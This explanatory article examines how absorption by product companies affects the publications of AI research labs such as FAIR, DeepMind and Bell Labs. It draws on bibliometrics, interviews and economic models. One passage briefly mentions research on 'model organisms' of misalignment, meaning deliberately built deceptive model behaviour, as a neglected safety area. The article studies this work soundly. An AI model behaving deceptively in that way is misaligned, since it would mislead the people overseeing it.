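# What happens to a research lab's publications after a product company absorbs it

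## The labs, their reorganisations and how a publication agenda is measured

A corporate research laboratory employs scientists to produce new knowledge, usually with some independence from the company's product schedule. The classic example is Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, where staff invented the transistor. The best-known labs in artificial intelligence (AI) are Microsoft Research; FAIR (Fundamental AI Research) at Facebook's parent company, Meta; Google Brain, which began inside Google; and DeepMind, which Google bought. Researchers at all four published a great deal, and people elsewhere, including at competitors, built on their work.

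Companies also buy labs, merge them, or make them report to somebody who runs products. People disagree about what this does to a lab's publications. Some, often former employees, think the topics narrow and more papers go unpublished. Others think researchers do better work close to products, where the data and the practical problems are. Still others think reorganisation is mostly a symptom of competition between companies, which would have changed the research whoever the lab reported to.

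The question matters for AI safety because a good part of safety research happens inside a handful of companies. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) surveyed Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI partly because leading developers are particularly well placed to study how to make advanced systems safe. They were also concerned that governments and charities funding safety research have to guess what companies will fund themselves, or they will pay for work that would have happened anyway and leave the real gaps open. If a lab's safety agenda depends on who runs the lab, funders need to revise that guess after every reorganisation.

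### What a lab can lose

A lab is absorbed to the extent that the company's product leadership takes control of its budget, staff, computing power or publications. It can lose control of one of these and keep the others, and a change to the organisation chart does not prove that it has lost any.

Budget is the hardest to see from outside. No corporate lab ever controlled its budget completely, since the owner pays. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) note in *Who is leading in AI?*, a comparison of companies' AI research, that firms settle research spending and cloud computing at company level, and that these decisions greatly affect what individual labs do. It therefore matters whether the person who divides the money is also responsible for products. Meta (2022) handed its central AI teams over to product groups on the condition that the groups keep investing in advances in AI as well as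 in existing systems, but such a condition protects research only as long as somebody enforces it.

Control over staff includes deciding who works on what, as well as hiring. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, split the company's AI work between a products team and a unit responsible for its Llama language models. FAIR stayed outside the new structure, but one of its teams moved to the Llama unit. A month later, in a memo that Fortune (2025) printed in full, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff that the company would ask several people from across its AI organisation to join a new lab for the next generation of models. A lab can lose the people behind a particular line of work in this way even if it keeps its name and director.

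Computing power has become a separate issue because modern AI experiments need so much of it. Meta planned to spend between $64 billion and $72 billion in 2025 on building data centres for AI, according to Fortune, a sum large enough to make dividing the machines a question for top management. *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025) reports that, according to former employees, FAIR got less computing power for its projects than the teams working on generative AI. Meta would neither confirm nor deny this. Most evidence on this point is similarly weak because outsiders have only people's recollections, not records of how computing power was allocated.

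The final factor is the right to publish. Most companies have some form of publication review, the internal approval a paper needs before release, and a company can add an embargo, a fixed delay between a paper's completion and its permitted release. When a company absorbs a lab, it matters who gives the approval and on what grounds. A lab can lose its place in the company but formally keep the right to publish. In June 2022 Meta moved FAIR into Reality Labs Research, part of its virtual and augmented reality division, and said in the same announcement that the lab's charter, including open science, would "remain unchanged". Eighteen months later, Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023) still praised the lab as a "beacon" of open research. Because these are a company's statements about its own openness, they are good evidence of official policy but rather poor evidence of what happened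 to any given manuscript.

The definition assumes that research leaders and product leaders are different people, and at DeepMind they no longer are. When Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, it put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. The April 2023 announcement by Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, was titled *Google DeepMind* and described the unit's work as research that would "help power the next generation of our products and services". In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis told staff that a vice-president of product would join the leadership team and that a new scientific board would oversee the direction of research. By August 2026 one job covered both research and product. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced that Koray Kavukcuoglu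 would run the unit and report to Pichai, with responsibility for frontier research, the development of the Gemini models and the Gemini app. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) points out that the post lacks the stand-alone title of chief executive that Hassabis had held.

Kavukcuoglu is responsible for an app with more than 950 million monthly users, which gives him product reasons to favour some uses of staff and computing power over others. That is a degree of absorption even though no outsider imposed it, because the definition depends on the person's job, not their career. One could still say that the researchers took over the product, since he started DeepMind's deep learning team and has spent 13 years at the lab. The absorption is probably milder than it would be under a manager who has never done research, though this is a guess about people and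 could easily be wrong.

### The reorganisations

Most of the evidence comes from four labs. According to Goldman, FAIR was founded in December 2013 and grouped with Meta's generative AI product team in January 2024. The memo in Fortune is from 30 June 2025, and Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* covers the further split in August. Gizmodo reports that DeepMind was founded in 2010 and sold to Google in 2014.

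| Lab | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs | 1984 | The Bell System breaks up; AT&T gives up its local telephone companies and keeps most of the lab |
| | 1996 | AT&T spins off its equipment business as Lucent, which takes most of the lab |
| | 2006 | Lucent merges with the French company Alcatel |
| | 2016 | Nokia takes over Alcatel-Lucent |
| Microsoft Research | 1991 | Microsoft founds the lab inside the company |
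| FAIR | December 2013 | Zuckerberg and the computer scientist Yann LeCun found the lab inside Facebook |
| | June 2022 | Meta moves it into Reality Labs Research |
| | January 2024 | Meta groups it with the generative AI product team |
| | June 2025 | Meta places it under the new Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| | August 2025 | Meta divides Superintelligence Labs into four groups, of which FAIR is one |
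| DeepMind | 2014 | Google buys the company |
| | April 2023 | Google merges it with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind |
| | August 2026 | Kavukcuoglu succeeds Hassabis as its head |

Changes at Bell Labs came about a decade apart, long enough for a research programme to end and its papers to stop before the next change. Meta moved FAIR four times in a little over three years. A late-2025 paper may report work that began under one arrangement, went through review under a second and was published under a third, so a change in FAIR's output can seldom be attributed to a single move.

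The table includes Microsoft Research as a comparison because it was never an independent lab and was never bought or merged into a rival one. If its publications changed in the same years and in the same way as FAIR's or DeepMind's, reorganisation is less likely to have caused the changes at those two labs.

### Counting papers, topics and people

A lab's publication agenda is its choice of what to study, how many papers to publish and what to hold back. People who worked inside a lab can describe all of this, but they do not agree. Goldman spoke to seven former Meta employees, one of whom said that FAIR had been "dying a slow death". LeCun, who was running the lab at the time, called the same events "a new beginning" and argued that a separate product group left FAIR free for long-term research. Former employees may have left because they were unhappy, and a serving chief scientist would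 find it hard to say publicly that the lab was dying. These possible biases explain the appeal of bibliometrics, the measurement of research through counts of papers, authors, affiliations and citations.

The simplest measure is the number of papers. Cottier and colleagues used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, to collect 66,175 AI and machine learning publications from January 2010 to June 2023 with at least one author at a leading company. Among the four groups compared here, those with fewer papers had more citations per paper. Microsoft had 14,550 papers with an average of 23 citations each, Google excluding DeepMind had 10,094 with an average of 43, Meta had 3,329 with an average of 56, and DeepMind had 755 with an average of 91. A lab that publishes half as much after a reorganisation has not necessarily lost half its influence, particularly if the work it dropped was rarely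 cited.

Older papers have had more time to collect citations, so Cottier and colleagues counted only citations from a paper's year of publication and the following three years. The count for a paper from 2025, the year of FAIR's last two moves, will therefore not be complete until the end of 2028. Citation counts also depend on the database. Semantic Scholar, another catalogue, showed about 1.9 times as many citations as OpenAlex on average, and 3.6 times as many for DeepMind's papers.

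A topic share is the proportion of a lab's papers in a given field. Sorting the papers takes judgement, because many fit more than one field. Delaney and colleagues read titles and abstracts and assigned each paper to the one field that fit best. Shares can mislead when the total changes. If a lab publishes 10 safety papers out of 100 one year and 15 out of 300 the next, the safety share halves, from 10 to 5 per cent, while the number of safety papers rises by half. The share is the better guide to a company's priorities, and the count shows how much work other researchers can read and use.

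All of these measures rest on affiliations, the employers that authors list on a paper, and on a rule for dividing the credit when the authors work in different places. Fractional counting credits an institution with the share of a paper that matches its share of the authors. Suppose a paper has four authors and two of them work at the lab. The lab then receives 2/4, or 0.5 of a paper, and its total for the year is the sum of such fractions:

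total credit = Σ (authors from the lab ÷ all authors), summed over every paper.

Cottier and colleagues used whole counting instead, so a paper with one author at Microsoft and another at Nvidia adds 1 to each company's count. Delaney and colleagues looked only at the first author, unless the paper appeared on the company's own website. The same four-author paper can therefore add 1, 0.5 or 0 to the lab's count.

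The choice between whole and fractional counting can decide whether a lab seems to have shrunk. A hypothetical lab publishes 100 papers a year, each with four authors. Before a reorganisation, two authors of each paper come from the lab. Afterwards only one does, and a university colleague takes the other place. Whole counting gives the lab 100 papers in both years, while fractional counting gives it 50 and then 25. Cottier and colleagues report that the counting method made little difference to their results, because only 3.6 per cent of their papers involved more than one of the 25 companies they had selected. That figure doesn't cover co-authors at universities, whose contributions could hide a lab's decline under whole counting.

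Researchers can also count how many people leave the company. The original Llama paper had 14 authors, and Goldman reports that more than half had left Meta within six months of its publication in February 2023. She also reports that at least eight top researchers left FAIR in the year before April 2025. FAIR had around 1,000 employees, so eight departures are less than one per cent. Whether that is high depends on the usual rate, which Goldman does not give. Eight senior people can also make up an entire research direction, and a headcount does not reflect their seniority. Counts of people leaving the company also miss those who move from the lab to a product team.

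### Where the counts go wrong

The most serious gap is unpublished work. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons why a company might keep safety research to itself: it may help competitors build more capable systems, it may have implications for national security, or the staff may not want to go through the process of writing a paper. A fall in the number of papers can thus mean that a lab does less research, or that it does as much as before and releases less. Outsiders have fewer results to use in either case, but anyone judging how much safety work a company does needs to know which has happened, and publication counts alone cannot show that.

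AI companies publish many results as blog posts, which catalogues and surveys restricted to papers leave out. Catalogues also miss some papers. Cottier and colleagues at first found just 81 works under OpenAI's name in OpenAlex, then added 82 more by matching titles on OpenAI's research page to entries in the catalogue. This one round of corrections lowered OpenAI's citations per author per year from 163 to 96, a fall of about 40 per cent, which shows how much such corrections can change a small lab's headline figures.

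OpenAlex had less data for 2022, and to a lesser extent for 2021, because Microsoft Academic Graph, one of its main sources, stopped adding new entries in May 2021. Somebody who used this data to compare FAIR's output in 2020 and 2022 would probably find a drop, and could easily blame the move to Reality Labs rather than late or incomplete indexing. Checking whether other labs dropped too works only if the gaps are about equally large everywhere, and Cottier and colleagues found that they are not. A text search turned up 1,182 works with DeepMind's name among the affiliations, against 801 under the catalogue's own label for the lab. For OpenAI the figures were 236 and 81.

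Authors who change employer before a paper appears cause a subtler error. The best example is AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. The original paper had no company affiliation, but a journal published a version in 2017, after one of the authors, Ilya Sutskever, had moved to OpenAI. OpenAlex credited OpenAI with the work, which had 18,199 citations. It also swapped two authors' affiliations, placing Sutskever at Google and Geoffrey Hinton at OpenAI. Cottier and colleagues removed the entry by hand. The same error can happen on a smaller scale whenever people leave a lab. If a researcher quits FAIR between finishing a paper and publishing it, they may list their new employer, and a competitor then gets credit for work that Meta paid for. Departures after a reorganisation can therefore lower a lab's count twice, because some research stops and credit for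 some finished work goes elsewhere.

A lab's publication count also depends on how the lab is defined. Delaney and colleagues use "DeepMind" for the old lab without Google Brain up to April 2023, and for the merged unit afterwards. Any series under that name gains a second lab's staff in the month of the merger, and would rise even if no one had written an extra paper. Adding Google Brain's papers to the earlier years would fix this, but identifying them can be difficult. Cottier and colleagues combined all of a company's research units except DeepMind, partly because the finer labels were unreliable. OpenAlex, for example, had placed a paper by a FAIR researcher under "Meta (Israel)", an office with which he had no known connection. Company totals of this kind are more reliable, but they hide the movement of research from a lab to a product team, which is what researchers studying absorption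 want to see.

### Alignment research and product safety

Delaney and colleagues define alignment as making AI systems act as their developer intends. Companies do two kinds of work related to it. Foundational alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue intended goals without a particular model release in view, such as developing a theory of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Product-facing safety work is the testing, filtering and training that makes a specific model fit for release, such as checking whether next month's model will help someone build a weapon. Both are useful, and a company that neglected the release checks would deserve more criticism than one that neglected the theory. But a product leader has a much more obvious reason to fund the checks than the theory.

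Delaney and colleagues sorted their papers into categories that cut across this line. They found 80 relevant papers from the three companies between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest category, with 31 papers, was improving human feedback. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it towards the sort of answer they prefer. The technique began as a safety idea and turned out to make chatbots more helpful, so every company with a chatbot has a commercial reason to refine it. The same category also includes debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments before a human judge. Debate was too undeveloped to help with any deployed product. Measuring the foundational share therefore requires looking at the papers themselves, because a table of topics like this one doesn't show it.

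The survey suggests where foundational research is most exposed. Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives for companies to do safety research: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and more useful products. They did not expect these incentives to grow much in three areas that had few or no papers. One was "model organisms" of misalignment, which are examples of deceptive or otherwise worrying behaviour built deliberately so that researchers can test remedies on them (one paper). The others were systems that are safe by design, for instance through formal proofs about their behaviour (two papers), and the risks that arise when AI systems interact (none). By contrast, nine papers dealt with safety evaluations, which directly inform decisions about release.

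A fair objection to reasoning from incentives in this way is that the founders of all three companies wanted, among other things, to reduce large-scale AI risks, and staff who care about a problem may work on it whether or not it is profitable. Delaney and colleagues knew this but left values out of the analysis because it was unclear how such values would translate into research priorities and because companies might become more profit-driven as the stakes rose. Absorption matters here because it moves decisions from people who may have joined a lab for its research to people responsible for its products. The total number of papers may not reveal the change. A lab could publish thirty safety papers a year both before and after a reorganisation, yet replace half of its foundational work with evaluations of its own models.

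## The view that absorption narrows and closes research

Several people who worked at FAIR and DeepMind think that once product leaders take these decisions, open-ended research (research chosen for its scientific interest, with no product depending on it) does not last long. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former DeepMind engineer who said that people hired before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". A researcher who left FAIR in 2021 told Goldman that he could once propose a project in robotics or speech recognition to his manager and then just do it. He left before Meta first moved the lab, so his knowledge of FAIR since then is mostly second-hand.

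Sid Jayakumar, who spent seven years at DeepMind, approves of the change, which makes his account more convincing. Smith (2023) interviewed him for *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* a few months after the merger with Google Brain. Jayakumar said that DeepMind had hired senior researchers to recreate an academic setting inside a company, and that those who valued the setting now felt that "what we were hired to do is no longer the priority". Another former research scientist told Smith that he left partly because he was not sure his fundamental work would survive the push towards products, though he did not report that anyone had cancelled it. Apparently, a lab can lose researchers because they expect absorption to threaten their work, even before product leaders have cut anything.

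Physicists had similar complaints about Bell Labs. Physics Today's *Bell Labs parent merges into communications giant* (2007) quotes Anthony Tyson, an astrophysicist who had worked there for 37 years. He thought the lab produced the science it did because a monopoly owned it, and that it had been declining since the government broke up AT&T in 1984. A research director at Hewlett-Packard called the decline of basic research at Bell Labs and other companies a "great American tragedy". People still at the lab were more positive, and one pointed out that research interests change because the company and its customers change. Tyson's explanation differs slightly from the AI researchers' because he blamed the loss of the monopoly, which would have put pressure on the lab whoever ran it.

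### How product control changes the research

The process starts with the budget. Before he left Meta, LeCun reported to Cox, the chief product officer, and then to Alexandr Wang, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun's exit highlights tensions in Meta's shifting AI strategy* (2025). Wang had come from the data company Scale AI to run Meta's work on its most advanced models. Both jobs require showing results on a product or a model fairly soon, whereas an open-ended project costs money now and may never produce a return. LeCun complained in an interview with the Financial Times that his side had plenty of new ideas and that the product teams preferred things that were safe and proven, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

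The company then allocates computing power by the same priorities. A DeepMind engineer told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that when something at Google is doing badly, the usual remedy is a huge reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". If the company's flagship model is late, it gets the machines first. Researchers on other topics can shrink their experiments or join the flagship project. If they join, the lab's topics change even though nobody banned the old ones. Research teams, as well as product managers, can cause fights over computing power. Goldman mentions a report that many of the original Llama researchers left after such a fight with another research team at Meta, whose model the company later abandoned.

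Promotion is supposed to have the same effect. If managers reward people for launches, an ambitious researcher will choose work that can launch. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with a senior Google executive, LeCun argues that the commercial effect of research may be twenty years away, so scientists need an earlier measure of success, which conference papers and citations provide. A company that stops counting these leaves long-term researchers with nothing to show at their annual review. This is the least documented step in the argument, since the former employees describe changed priorities but say little about promotion rules.

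On this view, absorption also tightens publication review. A product leader has reason to worry about papers that help a competitor or embarrass the company, and DeepMind's embargo on some generative AI papers is one result. Nicholas Carlini, who studies security flaws in machine learning, joined Google Brain in 2018 and left Google DeepMind in March 2025. In *Career Update* (2025), he wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" than when he started. He blamed DeepMind's leadership, which in his view did not share his belief that research on such flaws should be open by default. He gave no details of particular papers, so outsiders can't check whether the objections to them were commercial. He also said that he might appear from outside to have been publishing well, but had managed it only by forcing his way through regardless of the rules. For years, therefore,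 outsiders would not have seen the problem in his publication count.

Finally, researchers who value publishing leave, and others like them never apply. LeCun told Manyika that a company will struggle to hire good scientists if it forbids them to discuss their work. This probably makes the process harder to reverse, because the remaining staff care less about publishing and fewer people object the next time a manager tightens the rules or moves machines to the flagship model.

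### Why a company would direct its scientists

This can happen even when product leaders like research. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, built an economic model in which scientists accept lower pay in return for choosing their own work. An employer that grants this freedom saves on salaries but risks scientists spending their time on work that earns it nothing. It can instead pay them more and direct them to the project it wants. Aghion and colleagues were comparing universities with companies, but the same trade-off applies to a lab such as the old FAIR, which offered something like a university's freedom on a company's payroll.

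Suppose that a project has a probability *p* of success and is worth *V* to the company if it succeeds. Its expected value is then *pV*. A scientist with free choice would pick this project with probability α, and would otherwise work on something that is worth nothing to the company. The expected profit is:

- with free choice: α*pV* − the lower salary
- under direction: *pV* − the higher salary

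Directing the scientist is more profitable when the difference between the salaries is less than (1 − α)*pV*, the value the company expects to lose because an undirected scientist may work on something else.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher asks for 200,000 a year if she can choose her projects and 250,000 if she can't. Given the choice, she would pick the company's project nine times out of ten. Directing her costs the company an extra 50,000 and recovers a tenth of the project's expected value, so it is worthwhile only if that value exceeds 500,000.

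| Expected value of the company's project | Profit with free choice | Profit under direction |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 70,000 | 50,000 |
| 500,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 1,600,000 | 1,750,000 |

The expected value of a project rises as it gets closer to the market, because fewer things can still go wrong. Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug that needs ten successful stages of research and would then be worth $10 billion. If the chance of getting through the last nine stages is one in a thousand, success at the first is worth only about $10 million. It therefore makes sense to leave scientists free early on and direct them later. The same reasoning applies if the value of the final product jumps, as the value of a leading chatbot presumably did after ChatGPT. A company would then want to direct more of its researchers, even without reorganising.

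The example also shows a weakness in the argument. If the researcher would choose the company's project only half the time, a project worth 300,000 loses 50,000 with free choice and makes 50,000 under direction. With these two salaries, freedom is both profitable and better than direction only if she would choose the company's project more than 80 per cent of the time. Saving 50,000 on salary gives a company little reason to let people do as they like, and a lab whose freedom depends on that saving is vulnerable when budgets get tight.

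The stronger argument for freedom is that the researcher's own projects may be valuable to somebody else. In an extended version of the model, scientists who ignore the assigned project sometimes open up new lines of research. These are so far from a product that a company would lose money on them at the salaries it pays, but a university could pursue them profitably. Suppose the researcher who picks the company's project half the time has projects of her own that would be worth 300,000 on average to universities. Counting everyone's gains, free choice now yields 100,000 and direction yields 50,000. The company still loses 50,000 by leaving her free, so it directs her. Aghion and colleagues conclude that companies will develop the ideas they own along relatively narrow lines. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, a later paper on mouse genetics by Aghion, Dewatripont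 and colleagues, uses the model to predict that private researchers would concentrate on late-stage projects that lead to patents.

Aghion and colleagues think a company can't credibly promise its scientists freedom, even though it could in principle keep the promise, because the owner always has the right to change her mind. They acknowledge that some companies leave researchers alone part of the time, and mention that Google apparently gave certain employees a day a week for their own interests. They explain that a manager can direct people only if she understands their work well enough to know which project would be profitable, and learning this takes effort. The effort becomes more worthwhile as a project approaches the market, so control tightens. If this is right, absorption should tighten control further, because a product leader already knows what the product needs and has less to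 find out.

DeepMind's history shows how little a lab can do about this. According to a biography summarised in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), its founders recruited the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making it independent again, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let it go, without success. When Kavukcuoglu took over in August 2026, a Google spokesperson told Nolan that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Google may well mean it, but the researchers cannot enforce that assurance.

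### What scientists pay for freedom

The model assumes that scientists accept lower pay in exchange for freedom. This is hard to test because the most able scientists tend to get both better salaries and more freedom, so a simple comparison of jobs can hide the pay cut. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing different job offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists finishing their first postdoctoral post at a leading university or medical centre, and asked about each offer's salary, whether the employer allowed and encouraged publication, and whether they could continue their existing research.

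*Scientific workforce* (Williams 2015), a set of lecture notes for economics students at MIT, reports that Stern's main sample had 164 offers to 66 people. More science-oriented employers offered about 20 per cent less. The relationship disappeared when Stern ignored who had received which offer, which suggests that differences in ability had been hiding it. The pattern was similar when he left out academic jobs, so it doesn't just reflect universities paying less than companies. The invented researcher above also accepts 20 per cent less, 200,000 instead of 250,000.

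The estimate comes from only sixty-six biologists, whose salaries date from long before companies were bidding for AI researchers. It may also be too low for some people. Aghion and colleagues point out that scientists who would refuse a company job at any salary never appear in such a comparison, and a lab without freedom can't hire them. Williams notes that scientists may accept less money for the right to publish because papers help them get their next job. In that case, they don't necessarily value open science itself. They would still be likely to leave a lab that stopped them publishing, but a large enough pay rise could keep them.

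### What should happen if the view is right

If product control narrows research, a lab's topics should shift towards the company's products soon after a reorganisation, probably within a year or two, because papers take time to write and review. A shift that began well before the reorganisation, or that also appeared at Microsoft Research, would count against this view. Under the same model, a specialist in language models should lose the freedom to choose projects before somebody who works on nuclear fusion, because a manager gains most by redirecting people whose skills would help the flagship product.

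If this view is right, research-minded staff should also leave first. Tom Hurd, whose company Zeki Data tracks the movement of AI staff, told Nolan that DeepMind's "more research-heavy people" were looking for opportunities elsewhere. This fits, but well-published researchers also get the most offers from competitors, and the DeepMind staff Nolan interviewed also mentioned money and shares in companies about to go public. Where people go is more informative than whether they leave. Carlini went to Anthropic because he believed it would let him publish safety research. Anthropic also sells AI products, so the publication policy seems to have mattered more to him than the distance from a product.

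### Lost privileges or lost knowledge

A sceptic could reply that all these complaints come from people who have lost an unusually pleasant job. William Falcon, who did part of his PhD research at FAIR in 2019, told Goldman that researchers there could do a professor's work with far more computing power and a lot of money, and called it a "honeymoon period". Carlini admitted that it was a privilege to be able to leave an otherwise fantastic job over something he found "mildly annoying". Most employees will have limited sympathy with LeCun's view that "You don't tell a researcher what to do". Stern's result doesn't answer the sceptic, because it measures how much scientists value freedom and not how much their work benefits others.

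Louis Lanzerotti, a physicist who had worked at Bell Labs, told Physics Today that when companies publish less, physicists elsewhere no longer know which problems industry considers important. LeCun argues that publication also protects a company from its own mistakes. He told Manyika that he had seen ideas move up the hierarchy of industrial labs and look amazing because nobody had challenged them. Llama 4, which Meta's product group built, shows the value of outside scrutiny. LeCun admitted that the team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks, which made the results look better than they were. This came out almost as soon as Meta released the model.

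A researcher's departure doesn't always end the research. LeCun's new company is building on V-JEPA, a system he created at Meta that learns from video, and Carlini moved to Anthropic to continue his work on security. The loss is greater when a project needs a big lab's computing power or a team that has scattered, and when results go unpublished because the authors have left and nobody else will take the results through review.

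## The view that research gains from working close to products

Erik Meijer, a former Meta researcher, told Goldman that he was "never a fan" of research divisions inside companies like Meta, and thought it would be "great if FAIR disappears". He thinks a company that wants fundamental research should give universities money with no strings attached. He also thinks its own labs should work closely with product teams, so that researchers see production problems and the teams get results quickly. Meta laid off Meijer and his team in 2022, so he had no obvious reason to flatter the company.

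William Falcon was more resigned than enthusiastic about the return to building products. He felt nostalgic about the old FAIR, which he called a honeymoon period, but described the change as a "natural evolution". The change could be natural even if the research suffered. Meijer goes further, because he thinks industrial research works better when it is close to products.

### Why companies pay for research at all

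In *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, first published in 1990, the economist Rosenberg (2009) asked why companies fund basic research when it is widely thought to benefit society more than it benefits them. AcaWiki's summary of the paper lists several answers. Basic research is a very long-term investment, so it suits established companies that can plan far ahead. Taking part in research may also be the best way to keep up with a scientific community. And much of the basic research in companies was accidental, with people working on applied problems making fundamental discoveries, some of which won Nobel Prizes. This last answer favours putting scientists near products, where they meet problems they would never have thought of themselves. But they also need permission to follow up unexpected findings, and a manager with a launch deadline may not give it.

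In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) explain how research helps a company keep up with advances made elsewhere. They define absorptive capacity as a company's ability to recognise the value of new outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially. This ability depends largely on what the company already knows, and research is one of the main ways to acquire that knowledge. A company that has never trained a language model can read a competitor's paper on a new training method, but it will probably struggle to judge whether the method is good, let alone make it work.

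A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. Its staff miss the early signs that the field is becoming important. By the time they notice, catching up costs more, so the investment looks even less attractive.

The theory also gives a reason to bring researchers and product teams together, since scientists who understand an outside discovery are of little use to a company if the discovery never reaches the people who could apply it. Cohen and Levinthal quote a 1977 justification for keeping Bell Labs inside AT&T, which held that its researchers had to be free to think up new approaches but also "closely coupled to the problems and challenges where innovation is needed". They doubt that a company can simply buy the ability to use outside discoveries by acquiring another firm, because much of the necessary knowledge concerns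 the buyer's own products, routines and people. If they are right, Google may have got only part of the benefit of DeepMind when it bought the lab in 2014, and could get the rest only once the two sides worked together.

Cohen and Levinthal also warn against too much closeness. People who all share the same expertise communicate easily but can miss outside ideas. A lab staffed only by specialists in the company's current model would adopt improvements to that model quickly but be slow to spot its replacement. This is a problem for Meijer's plan too, because a company could fund excellent work at a university and be unable to use it. Product work keeps a company's knowledge fresh in areas close to its existing business, but Cohen and Levinthal think that using unrelated knowledge takes a separate, deliberate effort, which companies are reluctant to pay for.

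To test the theory, they looked at research and development spending as a share of sales in 1,302 lines of business. They expected companies that relied on basic science to do more research of their own, because basic science isn't tailored to a company's needs and so is harder to use than applied science. Spending did rise more with the relevance of basic science (a coefficient of 0.189) than with that of applied science (−0.080). These figures support the idea that companies do research partly to learn, but they are not evidence about whether the researchers should report to a product manager.

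Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2017), in *Back to Basics*, found a blunter motive. They matched scientific papers to patents for 4,736 listed American companies between 1980 and 2006. Companies went on to publish more when their own patents cited their papers, and less when the patents of close competitors did. Such benefits to others from research a company paid for are called spillovers. One citation from the company's own patents had about the same positive effect on its future publications as the combined negative effect of four external citations:

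net effect ≈ internal citations − (external citations ÷ 4).

By this rough rule, a hypothetical lab with 10 internal and 20 external citations scores 10 − 5 = 5, and its owner has reason to expand it. With only 2 internal citations and the same 20 external ones, it scores 2 − 5 = −3. Arora and colleagues conclude that companies do research mainly to use the results rather than to absorb outside knowledge, and that corporate scientists have to keep showing that their recent work is useful.

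This is probably the best evidence for integration, because it suggests that a lab close to products has a safer budget. The link with internal use was also stronger for new and basic research, so scientists could benefit without restricting themselves to small product improvements. The same evidence suggests that a lab's budget is less safe if it publishes everything and its owner uses little of it. FAIR was not quite in that position, since Goldman reports that its work helped Meta tag photographs and moderate content. Patents may be a poor record of how software companies use research, and the data end before any of the AI labs except Microsoft Research had got going.

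### Google's hybrid model

Google had organised its research in a similar way before it bought DeepMind. *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research* (Spector, Norvig and Petrov, 2012) describes how the company combined research and engineering to benefit users "within a few years at most". The same team typically explored an idea, wrote the software and helped run the resulting service, usually writing production or near-production code from the first day. This avoided having a lab hand a prototype to engineers who had not helped make it, though work could still move between teams in several ways.

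| Where the work began | What happened next | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Product team | Solving a new engineering problem produced a research result | MapReduce, a system for processing data on many machines |
| Research group | The group built and ran a new service | Google Translate |
| Research group | Product engineers adopted the technique | Audio and video fingerprinting at YouTube |
| Both together | The product team used the joint result | Algorithms for selecting advertisements |
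| Product team | The research group took over, with more time and resources | YouTube recommendations |

The first route was the most common. Welsh (2012), in a blog post also called *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research*, wrote that most research at Google happened during the everyday work of building products.

Spector and colleagues allowed long projects but tried to break them into shorter steps with measurable results, each of which might have commercial value. They reported that Google published 13 papers in 2003, 130 in 2006 and 279 in 2011. The company was growing quickly, so these figures don't show that the model made researchers more productive. Critics still complained that Google published too little. Spector and colleagues replied that its researchers had other ways to make a difference, and that their fewer papers could have more impact because they described systems that had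 been used in practice.

Spector and colleagues acknowledged that researchers who spend their days with product teams can miss new developments elsewhere, and that the model probably encourages incremental work. They compared their method to climbing a hill one step at a time, and admitted that it might fail if progress needed large leaps in very different directions. Google tried to compensate with visiting academics and a few projects that were more radical, such as self-driving cars. Spector and colleagues were describing their own employer and did not compare it with other companies, so their article is stronger evidence of how the model worked than of whether it outperformed others.

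Part of the 2012 argument survives at Google almost unchanged. In a 2026 conversation that The Transcript Desk published as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, Koray Kavukcuoglu argued that researchers need people to use a model to find out what it should be able to do. The host, Logan Kilpatrick, who also works at Google DeepMind, said that a team that stays in a bubble ends up optimising for benchmarks. But the many small groups that Spector and colleagues wanted, which would test ideas quickly on users, have gone, at least from the main project. The Gemini leaders wanted one very large group to build one model. Jeff Dean, who had helped to lead Google's earlier language models, recalled writing a half-page memo saying that it was silly to split ideas and computing power between Google Brain and DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu said that AI research had been much more academic ten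 years before and now required "a focused operation".

Google Research, which lost the Brain team in the merger, is closer to the original. In *Google Research 2025*, Matias (2025) describes a "magic cycle" in which research leads to products and real needs lead to new research. His examples include work on factual accuracy that began in 2021 and later went into Gemini 3, but also a method for mapping the connections between neurons in brain tissue, which has no obvious place in a Google product. Matias runs the organisation and was writing its annual review, so he had good reason to choose the best examples, but they show that Google was still paying for some research of this kind more than two years after the merger.

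In August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced that Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, who together created MapReduce, were leaving to start an independent company for discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering, with Google as a founding investor. Dean may have wanted a change after 27 years at Google, but two of the people who did most to make the hybrid model look good have chosen to do their next research elsewhere.

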